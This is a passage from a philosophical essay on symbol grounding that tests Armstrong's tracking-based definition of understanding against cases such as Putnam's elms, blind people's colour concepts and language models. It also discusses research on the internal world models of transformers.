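An observer could apply Armstrong's original definition without knowing how the agent works. To apply the repaired one, the observer has to cut off the agent's sources, swap its internal states and find out what explains its success. These tests are much harder to carry out, but they are still empirical, and two people with opposed intuitions about machines could agree on the results. Quigley and Maynard say that in a neural network with billions of parameters it isn't clear which parts make up the mechanism for something like spatial reasoning, and that outsiders who study a company's private system may be able to establish only correlation. They leave open whether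 correlation alone would then be grounding or "merely reliable coincidence".

Applying some of the conditions also takes judgement. For example, an observer has to decide whether a device in Truetemp's skull is one of his own resources, and the facts about the device may not settle it.

Block would see the repairs as conceding his point. He considers an opponent who excludes his lookup machine by ruling out methods that need exponentially growing resources, and he replies that anyone who puts a condition on internal processing has given up the idea that behaviour is enough. He also objects that people who add conditions only to exclude counterexamples can never be sure that another won't turn up. That is a fair description of how the three repairs came about, but the requirement of a causal model is less arbitrary than the other two, because Armstrong had already used one to explain why the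 meteorologist succeeds.

However, this requirement changes the claim. If the definition includes a causal model, then tracking implies the model by definition, and only the step from the model to understanding needs an argument. A causal model might well be enough for understanding, but then an agent that had one would understand whether or not it was currently tracking anything. Tracking would matter mainly as evidence of the model.

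Readers who tie understanding to consciousness would exclude the screen and the lookup table anyway. Truetemp is conscious of the syllable "dax" but doesn't understand it, so these readers have to say that being conscious of a symbol isn't enough and that he must be conscious of what it means. They would then require the same of any robot that met all three conditions. Harnad, who expects a robot with all of a person's abilities to have feelings too, could accept the repaired claim as a guide to which machines understand. If the robot ran on a program, Searle would reject the claim on all three readings, because he would regard the robot's causal model as more symbols for the man in the room to shuffle.

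## Understanding without reliable tracking

Armstrong's example of understanding without tracking is the same meteorologist a day later, off duty and with no interest in how warm the room is. If asked, the meteorologist gives a vague impression without looking at an instrument. Such guesses correlate poorly with the temperature, and wearing a thick jumper might distort them. But the meteorologist understands temperature as well as they did the day before.

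If the room is again equally likely to be at any of 16 temperatures, a meteorologist who always names the exact one provides 4 bits of information. If they say only "warmish" or "coolish", they provide at most 1 bit, even if they always pick the right half of the range.

People like this are common, so understanding doesn't entail tracking. Nor is poor tracking good evidence that somebody lacks understanding. Suppose that at any moment one in ten of those who understand temperature is tracking it widely, compared with one in 500 of the people and devices that don't understand it. Seeing wide tracking then multiplies the odds of understanding by 50, while seeing poor tracking multiplies them by only 0.9. An observer who began at even odds and saw poor tracking should still put the chance of understanding at 47 per cent.

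### If the meteorologist wanted to know

Armstrong suggests two ways to extend the empirical definition to the off-duty meteorologist. The first, a counterfactual one, counts their symbol as well grounded if it *could* be well correlated with the temperature if they really wanted it to be. An observer can test this by offering them a large bet. The meteorologist will probably fetch some instruments and move the thermometer out of the sun, whereas offering the thermometer a bet won't make it more accurate. Someone who panics when money is at stake might do worse, but a smaller bet would avoid the panic.

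A more serious problem is that some people would have to learn the concept first. Suppose a bright student has never heard of the dew point, the temperature at which moisture in cooling air starts to condense. If the student badly wanted to estimate it accurately, they could spend the weekend with a textbook and some instruments, and their estimates would be good by Monday. So it is already true on Friday that their symbol would track the dew point if they wanted it to, although they don't yet understand the term. They can want this without understanding the term, since they need only want to be right about whatever meteorologists call the dew point. Another student could phone a weather station every hour, and on Monday would track the dew point still without understanding it.

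A time limit would rule out the weekend of study, but it would also penalise slow methods and allow any lesson short enough to fit within it. A meteorologist might need an hour to find a working thermometer, while a single sentence was enough to explain the coloured stickers in Brandom's attic. We want to restrict the person to what they already know. That is sensible, but an observer who applies the restriction has to find out what the person already knows, which the counterfactual test was supposed to reveal.

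The test also excludes people who understand but lack instruments. The meteorologist might want to know the current temperature in a sealed hut on the other side of the world. They can guess reasonably well from the season and latitude, but however much they care, their guess won't change when somebody in the hut lights a stove. We could give them instruments as well as motivation in the imagined situation, but a video link to a temperature display in the hut would let anyone who can read numerals track the temperature. To separate the meteorologist from everyone else, we would have to provide evidence that needs interpreting, such as pictures of the frost on the window, and the test would again depend on what the person knows about frost.

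### What the meteorologist can predict

Armstrong's second suggestion is to look directly for what the agent knows. The off-duty meteorologist knows what happens to thermometers in sunlight, even if no thermometer is in the sun and they wouldn't care if one were. Armstrong therefore examines the agent's model of the symbol instead of the symbol's value. On this version, the symbol is grounded if an observer can use the agent's model, in many different environments, as reliable evidence of how the referent behaves.

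The original definition compares "20" with the actual temperature. The new definition compares what the agent expects to happen under certain conditions with what does happen. For example, an observer could ask twenty yes-or-no questions, such as whether a thermometer's reading would rise if someone painted it black and left it in the sun, and then test each answer. Someone who guessed would get at least 19 right only about once in 50,000 attempts. The meteorologist could get that many right without running any tests or knowing how warm the room was.

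The meteorologist could also answer carelessly. Unless the observer can inspect the model inside the meteorologist's head, the test still requires enough motivation to answer twenty questions carefully. But this is much less than the counterfactual version requires, because the meteorologist doesn't need to learn anything or find any equipment.

Armstrong's new version is a second definition, although he presents it as an extension of the first. The display that shows the median of 31 thermometers can track the temperature without a model of it, while the off-duty meteorologist has a model but isn't tracking the temperature. Inferring the second definition from the first therefore requires an argument, such as Richens and Everitt's theorem about coping with interference. The second definition is much closer to the classical one, but it replaces "understands what the symbol means" with something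 an observer can test, roughly Marconi's inferential competence with the added requirement that the conclusions be true.

The requirement is for true predictions rather than a true theory. Some eighteenth-century chemists believed heat was a weightless fluid that flowed from hot things to cold ones. They were wrong, but they could predict what a thermometer would do in the sun, so they would meet the requirement. This seems right, since it would be odd to say they didn't know what "hot" meant.

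Searle wouldn't accept this as a restatement of the classical definition, because he denies that a model is enough for understanding. The relay screen also passes if the meteorologist types in answers about sunlight as well as temperatures. So we still have to require that the model be the agent's own and that the agent use it. Once the definition includes those conditions, it no longer needs to mention tracking.

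### Elms and beeches

In the 1970s the philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and that his concept of one was exactly the same as his concept of the other. Yet when he said "elm" he was referring to elms, and he would have been wrong to call a beech an elm.

Putnam did know that elms are deciduous. Suppose he looks at 50 elms, 50 beeches and 100 pines, and says which might be elms. He accepts the elms and beeches and rejects the pines. His answers carry 0.31 bits of information about whether a tree is an elm, and a full bit about whether it is an elm or a beech. He would give the same answers if asked which trees might be beeches. If we went by correlation alone, we would have to conclude that he used both words for the same thing.

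He explained the difference by what he called the division of linguistic labour. Many people buy, wear and talk about gold rings, but only a few can tell whether a ring is really gold, and everyone else relies on them. In the same way, foresters can recognise elms, and Putnam's word "elm" refers to the trees they would pick out. He compared such words to a steamship, which needs a crew, rather than a hammer, which one person can use. If we treat the whole community as the agent, its word "elm" tracks elms very well.

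Putnam imagined a distant planet, Twin Earth, where people use "elm" for beeches and "beech" for elms, to show that nothing in his own head determined which tree he meant. His double there has the same thoughts and abilities as he does, but is talking about beeches when he says "elm". An observer who tested each man's guesses or his model of trees would get identical results for both. To find out which tree each man means, the observer would have to see which experts he relies on.

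The counterfactual definition sets too low a bar for understanding "elm". Putnam would ask a forester if he really wanted to identify elms, but so would someone who didn't even know that elms are trees. The model-based definition does better. Putnam can predict that an elm will lose its leaves in autumn, and if a forester tells him that a tree is an elm, he can infer that it isn't a beech. But he can't predict anything else about elms that he wouldn't also predict about beeches. By this definition he partly understands the word, which seems a fair description of someone who can follow a conversation about elms but couldn't manage a woodland.

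In another of Putnam's examples, the liquid in the lakes of Twin Earth looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, however hard they tried, and he estimates that scientists would have needed about fifty years to find the difference. Putnam says that people on the two planets *understood* the word "water" differently in 1750. It seems better to say that they understood it equally well, since they could make the same predictions about what they drank, but that it referred to different liquids. Armstrong's gloss on the classical definition, that the agent understands what a symbol "means and refers to", doesn't separate understanding from reference.

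### Unicorns and prime numbers

Some words, such as "unicorn", have no referent to track. An observer who knows that unicorns don't exist has no uncertainty about whether one is present, so no symbol can reduce it. Mutual information is therefore zero for everyone, including an expert on medieval bestiaries. Armstrong's other measure, conditional entropy, instead gives everyone a perfect score, including people who have never heard of unicorns.

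The philosopher Roderick Chisholm used such cases to argue that thoughts can't be about things by virtue of a physical relation to them. If the sun shines on a garden, both must exist, but a person can hope to meet a unicorn even though there are none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an obvious reply, that we build the concept of a unicorn from concepts of things that do exist, such as horses, horns and foreheads. Harnad's concept of a zebra is built the same way, and someone with such a concept of a unicorn would recognise one if it turned up. The encyclopedia warns that this strategy has well-known difficulties, and that philosophers disagree about whether some of the simplest concepts might also be empty.

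If the strategy works for unicorns, both of Armstrong's extensions can use it, but with some difficulty. The counterfactual version requires imagining a world with unicorns in it as well as a motivated speaker. The model-based version requires evidence of how the referent behaves, but unicorns don't exist and so have no behaviour. An observer can check what someone expects of horses and horns, but can only consult the stories to check whether they are right that a unicorn's horn would cure poison.

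The largest prime number below a million exists, but it is 999,983 in every environment, so a symbol can't vary with it. A broken display stuck on that number would always match it. A person who understands the phrase might still carelessly guess 999,997, which isn't prime because it equals 757 × 1,321.

The counterfactual version works unusually well here. Someone who understands "prime" can find the answer by hand, using only the 168 primes below 1,000 as divisors. An observer can also vary the referent by changing the limit. The largest prime below 100 is 97, and the largest below 1,000 is 997. Unlike the stuck display, a person who can find the right answer for any limit has a symbol that tracks "the largest prime below *n*" as *n* changes.

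The requirement of a *causal* model doesn't fit mathematics, because numbers don't cause anything and nobody can intervene on them. A person who understands primes can explain why no even number above 2 is prime, and that explanation relies on logical connections. To cover mathematics, the model-based definition must allow the agent's model to represent these connections as well as causal ones.

### Colour words without sight

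People who are blind from birth use colour words, although they can't apply them by looking. The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could give them an understanding of colour. In his view, a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow could repeat the fact but might think that "yellow" described the flower's texture.

*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. The participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, then by skin texture and by colour. The researchers recorded how often each group put each pair of animals together. The two groups' results correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Sighted participants consistently made a pile of white animals, a pile of pink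 ones and so on, and blind participants did not.

Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. For example, 55 per cent of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish, while 75 per cent of the sighted ones said that sharks have skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily. The same reasoning led 30 per cent of the blind participants to say that elephants have fur. It helps little with colour, because animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, we would expect them to do best on colour, because sighted participants found it easiest to put into words. They described their colour piles in a word or two, but their shape piles at length and in very different ways.

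This would support Locke if knowing about colour meant knowing which things are which colour. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, therefore also studied what 20 adults blind from birth and 19 sighted adults knew about why things have their colours. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports that only half of the blind participants said that bananas were yellow, while nearly all the sighted ones did. But the two groups gave similar answers when asked how likely two objects of the same kind were to share a colour. Both thought that two strawberries or two stop signs would probably match, and that two books were less likely to.

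The researchers then described objects on an imaginary island, such as green gems used for power and yellow devices that spray chemicals in the home. Nobody could have memorised facts about these objects, but the blind and sighted participants made the same distinctions between natural objects, objects whose colour serves a purpose and objects whose colour doesn't. With real objects, the blind participants had distinguished natural things from ordinary artefacts somewhat less sharply than the sighted ones. This difference was no longer detectable with the imaginary objects, which suggests that it came from gaps in the blind participants' knowledge of particular things.

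The participants also explained why objects have the colours they do. For objects such as stop signs, about half of each group mentioned convention, and about a quarter said that the colour makes the object easier to see. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) describes a blind person who thought polar bears were black and explained that this helps them absorb heat and stay warm. The colour is wrong, but the explanation shows that the person understood how colour and sunlight are connected. In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Marina Bedny, the study's senior author, says that talking to people conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts.

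Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours each of 60 artefacts was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, and many colours would help only one of each pair do its job. On average, a blind participant's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a reference group of 40 sighted people, compared with 0.72 for the other sighted participants. Separate volunteers rated how useful many colours would be for each object, and these ratings predicted the two groups' estimates almost equally well, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.84. One sighted participant said the fairy-tale books at home were colourful. A blind participant reasoned that such books are for children, and that colours grab a child's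 attention.

These are small samples, and the researchers recruited the blind participants in the animal and artefact studies at conventions of the National Federation of the Blind, so they may not be typical. But even a few people who understand colour without tracking it are enough to show that understanding doesn't require tracking. A more relevant doubt is whether blind people use what they know about colour. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants named the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. They may have had no reason to sort food by a property they never encounter.

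A blind person can't tell what colour an unfamiliar shirt is, but they could with a device that speaks the names of colours. They would then resemble the owner of Brandom's wand, except that they would know what follows from the answer, such as whether the shirt would be easy to see at night.

Blind people can reason about why a stop sign is red and what would happen if it weren't, so "empty talk", as Campbell would presumably call it, is a poor description of what they say about colour. They don't know what yellow looks like, and none of these experiments could have tested for that, but on the model-based definition they understand most of what sighted people understand about colour.

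That definition gives more plausible verdicts than the counterfactual one in most of these cases, though it needs help with elms, unicorns and primes:

| Case | Would the symbol track if its user wanted it to? | Does the user have a reliable model of the referent? |
|---|---|---|
| Off-duty meteorologist | Yes | Yes |
| Student who has never heard of the dew point | Yes, after learning what it is | No |
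| Meteorologist with no instruments in the hut | No | Yes |
| Putnam on elms | Only with an expert's help | In part, but his community determines which tree he means |
| Someone who understands "unicorn" | Only if there were unicorns | Only of the parts, such as horses and horns |
| Someone who understands "the largest prime below a million" | Yes, with pencil and paper | Yes, if the model can be logical rather than causal |
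| Blind person on "yellow" | Only with a device that names colours | Yes, except for what yellow looks like |

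## Language models and symbols learned from text

Blind people learn about colour largely from what others say, but they can connect what they hear with things they touch and use. A language model trained only on text has no such contact with the world. It learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of writing. Armstrong applied his definitions to GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and got different answers. GPT-3 can't observe the weather, so the word "snow" in its output is no evidence that it is snowing. But GPT-3 might still have a reliable model of snow, like a meteorologist shut in a room with no instruments.

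### Snow, "snow" and what people write

Armstrong separates three relations that someone could know about. The first is between snow and low temperatures in the world, the second is between the words "snow" and "cold" in text, and the third is between the weather and what people write, since someone caught in a blizzard will probably mention it in their diary. A meteorologist might know all about the first relation but not what people write in diaries, while a journalist might know what people write about storms without knowing what causes them. Armstrong thinks GPT-3 may know only the second relation, though possibly better than any human does.

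If so, GPT-3's model is reliable evidence about the word "snow", and Armstrong calls this a grounding "as text". In most conversations, nobody could distinguish it from a grounding in the weather. People usually write true things about snow, so a program trained only on their writing will also produce true sentences, such as "snow makes roads slippery". To find out which relation a program has learned, an observer needs a case where the text alone and the weather would lead to different continuations.

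In Armstrong's example, the last entry in a diary ends with the diarist planning to go on a 2-day holiday if it's sunny tomorrow, and to leave the diary at home. A program that only continues patterns in the text will write another entry like the previous ones. A program that predicts the weather, and then what the diarist will do, will leave the next page blank if it predicts sun. Extreme weather might lead to a very long entry if the diarist is stuck at home, or none if the diarist is stuck at work.

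Suppose a program that models the weather would leave the page blank 90 per cent of the time, and one that models only text would do so 5 per cent of the time. A blank page then raises the odds that the program models the weather 18-fold. But Armstrong points out that if the diary already contains several such promises followed by blank pages, a program can learn the pattern from the text. Both programs might then leave the page blank 90 per cent of the time, so a blank page would not help tell them apart. Since GPT-3 was trained on a large part of the internet, it is hard to be sure that any test was new to it.

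To leave the page blank, the program also has to expect sun, not just understand the promise. A program that understood the promise might still write an entry because it expected rain. An observer could separate these two abilities by stating in the text that the next day was sunny.

Armstrong raises the same doubt about Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it's too large" and the same sentence with "small" in place of "large". The task is to say what "it" refers to. This is easy for anyone who can picture a trophy and a suitcase, but a program that had seen enough similar sentences could also get it right. One reader replied that researchers now use WinoGrande, a version with many of the textual clues removed, and that GPT-3 scored 70 per cent on it without any examples, compared with 94 per cent for people and 50 per cent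 for guessing. The reader also cited multiplication as a case where GPT-3 had clearly learned something deeper than patterns in text, and Armstrong agreed that this was a good example.

### Tricking GPT-3

Armstrong also tested GPT-3 with the beginning of a text written as instructions to whoever continued it. The writer was to say whether they were human, avoid lists, write numbers as words, put every third sentence in another language and, if possible, avoid the letter "e". The last item on the list broke off mid-sentence. GPT-3 completed it with a remark about the children's novel *Island of the Blue Dolphins*, then added more numbered items about the book and its author, breaking nearly every rule. Armstrong concluded that GPT-3 treated the instructions as text to imitate and that nothing in its behaviour suggested that it understood them. He thought most humans would have understood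 them easily.

The writer Gwern objected that there was no right way to continue the text, because it stopped partway through the list, with nothing to indicate that the instructions had ended, and the list broke its own rules from the start. Gwern also recalled a classroom trick, which most people fail, in which a sheet tells pupils to read everything before they begin and ends with an instruction to write only their name. Another reader compared GPT-3 to someone who watches a typist through one-way glass and gets an electric shock for every keystroke they fail to predict. After rule 11, such a person would surely predict rule 12, however well they understood the rules.

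Several readers then wrote passages that followed most of the instructions, but they knew they were taking a test. GPT-3 didn't follow the instructions, but its task was to predict how the text would continue, and a longer list was a sensible prediction. The trap therefore doesn't show whether GPT-3 could have followed them.

A later experiment by Armstrong and two collaborators avoids this problem because its text describes events that a good prediction has to take into account. The text described a woman going to work and repeated on every line that she died on Friday the 5th. GPT-3 gave a probability of over 99.7 per cent to her going to work at the office on the Saturday. When the researchers mentioned her death only once, that probability fell to about 43 per cent. "She was found dead" got 34 per cent, "she died" got 11 per cent, and continuations in which she had the weekend off got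 about 11 per cent.

Armstrong's explanation is that three patterns were competing: repeating the earlier sentences, accounting for her death, and accounting for the weekend. Mentioning her death on every line strengthened the first pattern so much that the death itself no longer mattered. He concluded that GPT-3 had some understanding of the words, but not a lot. One reader suggested checking this by changing the date of her death to Sunday the 7th. If "she was found dead" were still just as likely on the Saturday, GPT-3 would be responding to the word "died" and not to what had happened.

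### An encyclopaedia in Linear A

Armstrong imagines an encyclopaedia written in Linear A, which is useless to its readers until they find a short text in both Linear A and English. The example shows why a program might learn a lot from text and still not know what the text is about. *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* calls the contents of such a book pure syntax, since the book gives only the relations between symbols. But those relations come from people who dealt with the world, so they carry information about it.

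Suppose someone reading a book suspects that "snark" means fur and that "gavagai" means either a rabbit or a cooked meal. "Gavagai" probably means a rabbit if "snark" almost always appears where it does, and a cooked meal if "snark" almost never does. The relation between the two words helps determine what "gavagai" refers to, but the reader had to start with a guess about "snark".

One reader of Armstrong's essay argued that nobody would need the bilingual text if the book were large enough, because it describes a world its readers share. Suppose four words always follow one another in a repeating cycle. If they name the seasons, there are eight ways to match them, since the cycle could start at any season and run in either direction. If a word for snow appears mainly with one of the four, two ways remain, and a word for harvest could settle which is right. The reader would also have to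 guess the words for snow and harvest, but a wrong guess would soon conflict with thousands of other passages.

This seems right about a human reader of the encyclopaedia, who already knows that it snows in winter and can look for a translation that makes the book true. A program that has read only the encyclopaedia has nothing to compare it with. For example, a human reader who learns that most people write with the hand that the book calls "dax" can work out that "dax" means right. The program can learn this too, along with the fact that the heart is slightly towards the other side and every other fact that connects the words for left and right, but it can't work out from these facts which side is which.

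If someone connected the program to a camera and labelled one hand in one picture, everything it had learned about left and right would apply to what it saw. The text had already supplied nearly all the information except the link between those words and the images.

### Can words learned from text refer?

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar point in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their replies, although it has never seen anything they talk about. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It manages small talk well, but when the other person faces an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller concluded that a system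 trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning.

The bear attack in Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment was a poor test, because a language model that has read many accounts of bears and weapons can give sensible advice. The octopus failed because the islanders had never discussed bears, and a person who had never heard of bears might fail too. But Bender and Koller could reply that the model's advice shows only that somebody who understood bears once wrote about them, just as the relay screen in the corridor displays correct temperatures because somebody else has worked them out.

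Harnad still thinks text is not enough for grounding, which he says requires a robot that can do everything a person can. In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek* (2025), he calls language models "ungrounded tools (like dictionaries) for the grounded user". He attributes many of the models' remarkable abilities to biases that appear in language at very large scale.

In *Can ChatGPT Be Grounded Top-Down?*, Harnad also estimates that about 1,000 directly grounded words, whose referents a learner has come to recognise through the senses, would be enough to define all the others. This number comes from treating a dictionary as a network, with a link from each word to the words it helps to define. Some definitions are circular. If "big" means "not small" and "small" means "not big", a learner has to know one of the two already. Harnad looks for the smallest set of words that breaks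 every such circle. A learner who knows these words can work out the rest one after another.

Harnad denies that connecting 1,000 of a language model's words to a camera and a robot arm would ground the model, because he thinks grounding can't start from the text and work down. He dismisses talk of such "hybrid" systems, and compares them to a toddler robot equipped with a dictionary or a language model. The toddler may understand a little, but the dictionary or model doesn't add to its understanding until the toddler can connect the words with what it has learned for itself.

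This is too strict about a program that has learned from labelled pictures as well as text. A program that can pick out horses in photographs has something like the detectors in Harnad's theory. It is far from the robot he requires, but by his account it has the beginnings of the layer that GPT-3 lacked. Whether it now uses the words and pictures together seems more important than which it learned first.

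Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen ask only whether a language model's words refer to anything, and they argue that the words may refer even though they appear not to. A model learns from text in which people used words to talk about particular things, and this history may be enough for the model's words to refer to the same things. The model might inherit reference from these writers, much as Putnam's word "elm" gets its referent from people who can recognise elms.

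If they are right, a model could refer to snow while understanding little about it, and classical grounding requires more than that. It is also debatable whether a language model belongs to the community in the required sense. Putnam would have let a forester correct his use of "elm", whereas a parrot that says the word is only repeating a sound it has heard.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask whether a model's internal states, which are lists of numbers called vectors, are grounded, rather than its words. Their answer relies on function, as Shea's theory does. After the first stage of training, companies usually train a model further on people's judgements of its answers. If people reward true answers, an internal state that matches some fact about the world may persist because of that match. The state then has the function of representing that fact, and can misrepresent it.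 They add that predicting text may occasionally be enough alone to produce such states, and that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding.

A system that only reads and writes could plausibly acquire states with referents this way. But the people who judge its answers can reward only what they believe is true. If they share a misconception about sharks, training will favour a state that matches their belief over one that matches the facts. As with the network that saw only black cats and white dogs, the reward may not determine which of two closely correlated things a state stands for. Training on problems that a program can check, such as arithmetic, avoids this difficulty because the reward depends on whether the answer is correct.

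### Predicting well with the wrong map

Researchers have studied the internal states of small models trained on carefully chosen data. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-3, on directions for journeys through Manhattan. Each set of directions consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" and "east". The transformers never saw the real map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

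Nearly every turn the transformers suggested was possible, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of journeys it had never seen. The researchers also trained a simple program, called a probe, to work out the current intersection from a transformer's internal state, and it was right more than 90 per cent of the time. By Armstrong's original definition, an observer who could read that state would have very good evidence of where the car was.

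Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the transformers had a consistent map. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same turns should be possible from there on, but the transformers' predictions often differed between such routes. On a scale where a true map scores 1, transformers trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and those trained on random journeys scored 0.50. When the researchers reconstructed a map from the directions, some streets ran in impossible directions and others had to pass over neighbouring streets.

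The faulty maps mattered when something interfered with the journey. The researchers sometimes replaced the transformer's chosen turn with a random possible one, as a road closure might, and checked whether it could still give valid directions to the destination:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random journeys |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% valid | 99% valid |
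| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The transformer trained on shortest routes is an example of tracking over a narrow set of environments. Its internal state matched the car's location on ordinary journeys, but it couldn't handle a few wrong turns. The training of the transformer given random journeys covered far more varied situations, and that transformer handled wrong turns much better and had a more coherent map. This is roughly what we would expect from Armstrong's argument, although even that transformer failed half the time to treat two routes to the same place alike.

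To find out whether the transformers used the location the probe found, researchers would have to alter it, as others did with the Othello network's record of the board. But even a model that uses such a record for the task it learned may not use it for any other task.

### Kepler without Newton

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the next positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means a perfect match. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, because he had discovered that they are ellipses. But Isaac Newton's law of gravity also explains why they are ellipses, and applies to many other things. Under this law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of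 their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

To find out whether the transformer had learned anything like Newton's law, the researchers trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A model that already used forces to predict orbits should need only a few examples. The transformer's predictions for our own solar system were poor, even after training on 1 per cent of the true forces. The researchers then trained it on forces from a larger set of solar systems and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Each of five samples produced a different formula, and all five were nonsense. Three depended on the mass of one body but not on distance. A comparison program with direct access to the masses, positions and speeds recovered Newton's law every time.

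The researchers found something similar with Othello. A transformer trained on 20 million games predicted a legal move about 90 per cent of the time. They then gave it small new tasks whose answers depended only on the position of the pieces. If it used the board to learn these tasks, it should have given the same answer for any two games that had reached the same position. On a scale of this consistency, where 0 is no better than an uninformative model and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70, while a transformer that had never seen a game scored 0.71. The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the board. It learned only as much about the board as it needed to predict the next move, since its reconstructions were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves.

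Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the planetary failure to how the transformer received its data. The earlier researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and treated each interval as a separate word. At the start of training, the transformer therefore had no information about which intervals were neighbours. After training, its internal map of space was still so distorted that circular orbits became fuzzy clouds, which prevented it from finding a law that depends on distance.

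Liu and colleagues gave their transformers ordinary numbers instead, and added small errors to the training data so that the transformers learned to recover from their own mistakes. This was enough for them to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. The researchers then limited how many past positions a transformer could use. Over a short interval Δt, Newton's laws give approximately:

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

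A planet's acceleration depends on its current position, so its last two positions are enough to predict the next one. When a transformer was given only a few recent positions, it could no longer fit a whole ellipse, and its internal states came to represent gravitational forces.

The two kinds of transformer could predict undisturbed orbits about equally well, but we would expect them to differ if something knocked a planet off course. An ellipse fitted to its old positions would be wrong, whereas a calculation from forces would need only two new positions to recover. The experiment therefore supports the view that tracking under interference requires more than tracking in calm conditions. It also shows that a failure like the one in 2025 may come from a particular model's design rather than from learning by prediction in general. But Liu and colleagues already knew Newton's laws when they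 decided how much of the past to hide, so some of the knowledge that made the system succeed was theirs, as it was with the designer of the white box around a thermometer.

### Tests made for people

A language model's answers are easier to study than its internal states, and most tests of language models are exams written for people. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask when it is reasonable to use such exams to test models. An exam contains only a few of the possible questions about a concept, but it works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks the second line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a well-chosen question will reveal the mistake.

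"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" calls a set of questions a keystone if no human who misunderstands the concept could answer all of them correctly. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no human does, it might answer every question in the keystone and still get others wrong. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, failed to produce a rhyme when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, and then correctly said that its words didn't rhyme.

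To measure how common this was, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined them correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When tested on the concepts they had defined correctly, they misjudged whether something was an example in about 27 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They failed 40 per cent of the time when asked to produce an example, and just as often when asked to edit one.

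The researchers also asked models to produce examples and later to judge them. On a scale where 0 means that a model was always consistent and 1 means that its consistency was no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64, but o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, scored 0.03. Learning from text therefore does not inevitably produce this inconsistency. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, scored 0.04 but failed to produce a correct example 39 per cent of the time.

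These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current ones. It would also help to know how many mistakes people make on the same tasks. The researchers give examples of mistakes that no human who understood the concept would make, but some questions asked whether internet forum posts showed a particular psychological bias, and people who understand the bias could easily disagree. Even in people, a correct definition doesn't always show understanding, since students sometimes memorise definitions they can't apply. To check this, the researchers also required correct answers to several practical questions, but performance on further questions improved only modestly.

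A correct definition can be much stronger evidence of understanding in a person than in a language model. Suppose, for illustration, that nearly everyone who understands a rhyme scheme can define it, but only one in 20 people who don't understand it can. A correct definition then multiplies the odds that a person understands the scheme by almost 20. If nearly all models that understand it can define it, but so can nine in ten that don't, a correct definition multiplies the odds for a model by only about 1.1. So even someone who accepts the evidential reading of Armstrong's claim has to work out separately how much a correct definition raises the odds for language models.

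Marconi's two competences describe the results fairly well. The models were better at connecting a word with other words than at applying it, even to things made of words. JB, the patient who could match words to definitions but had trouble naming what he saw, shows that people's understanding can also be uneven. But his difficulty was visual, so no one would expect him to define a rhyme and then fail to produce one.

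### A forecast and a physics exam

In 2020, Armstrong's doubts about grounding led him to suspect that GPT-3 and its successors would plateau at or near the best human ability. He thought a program could write like a person by using a model of how people write, which would be much simpler than a full model of physics and biology. A program that succeeded with the simpler model would not need to develop the better one. Even if the better model would eventually improve the program's performance, each small step towards it would have to do so too, which he thought very unlikely.

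The argument underestimates what predicting text requires. A journalist can copy yesterday's temperatures from a weather station into a newspaper, but a program that has to predict them needs to know something about the weather. Text also contains experimental results, election outcomes and the answers to long calculations, which are far harder to predict than to write down. Training therefore continues to reward a better model of the world even after a program can write as well as a person. Armstrong may still be right that the program has no easy path to such a model.

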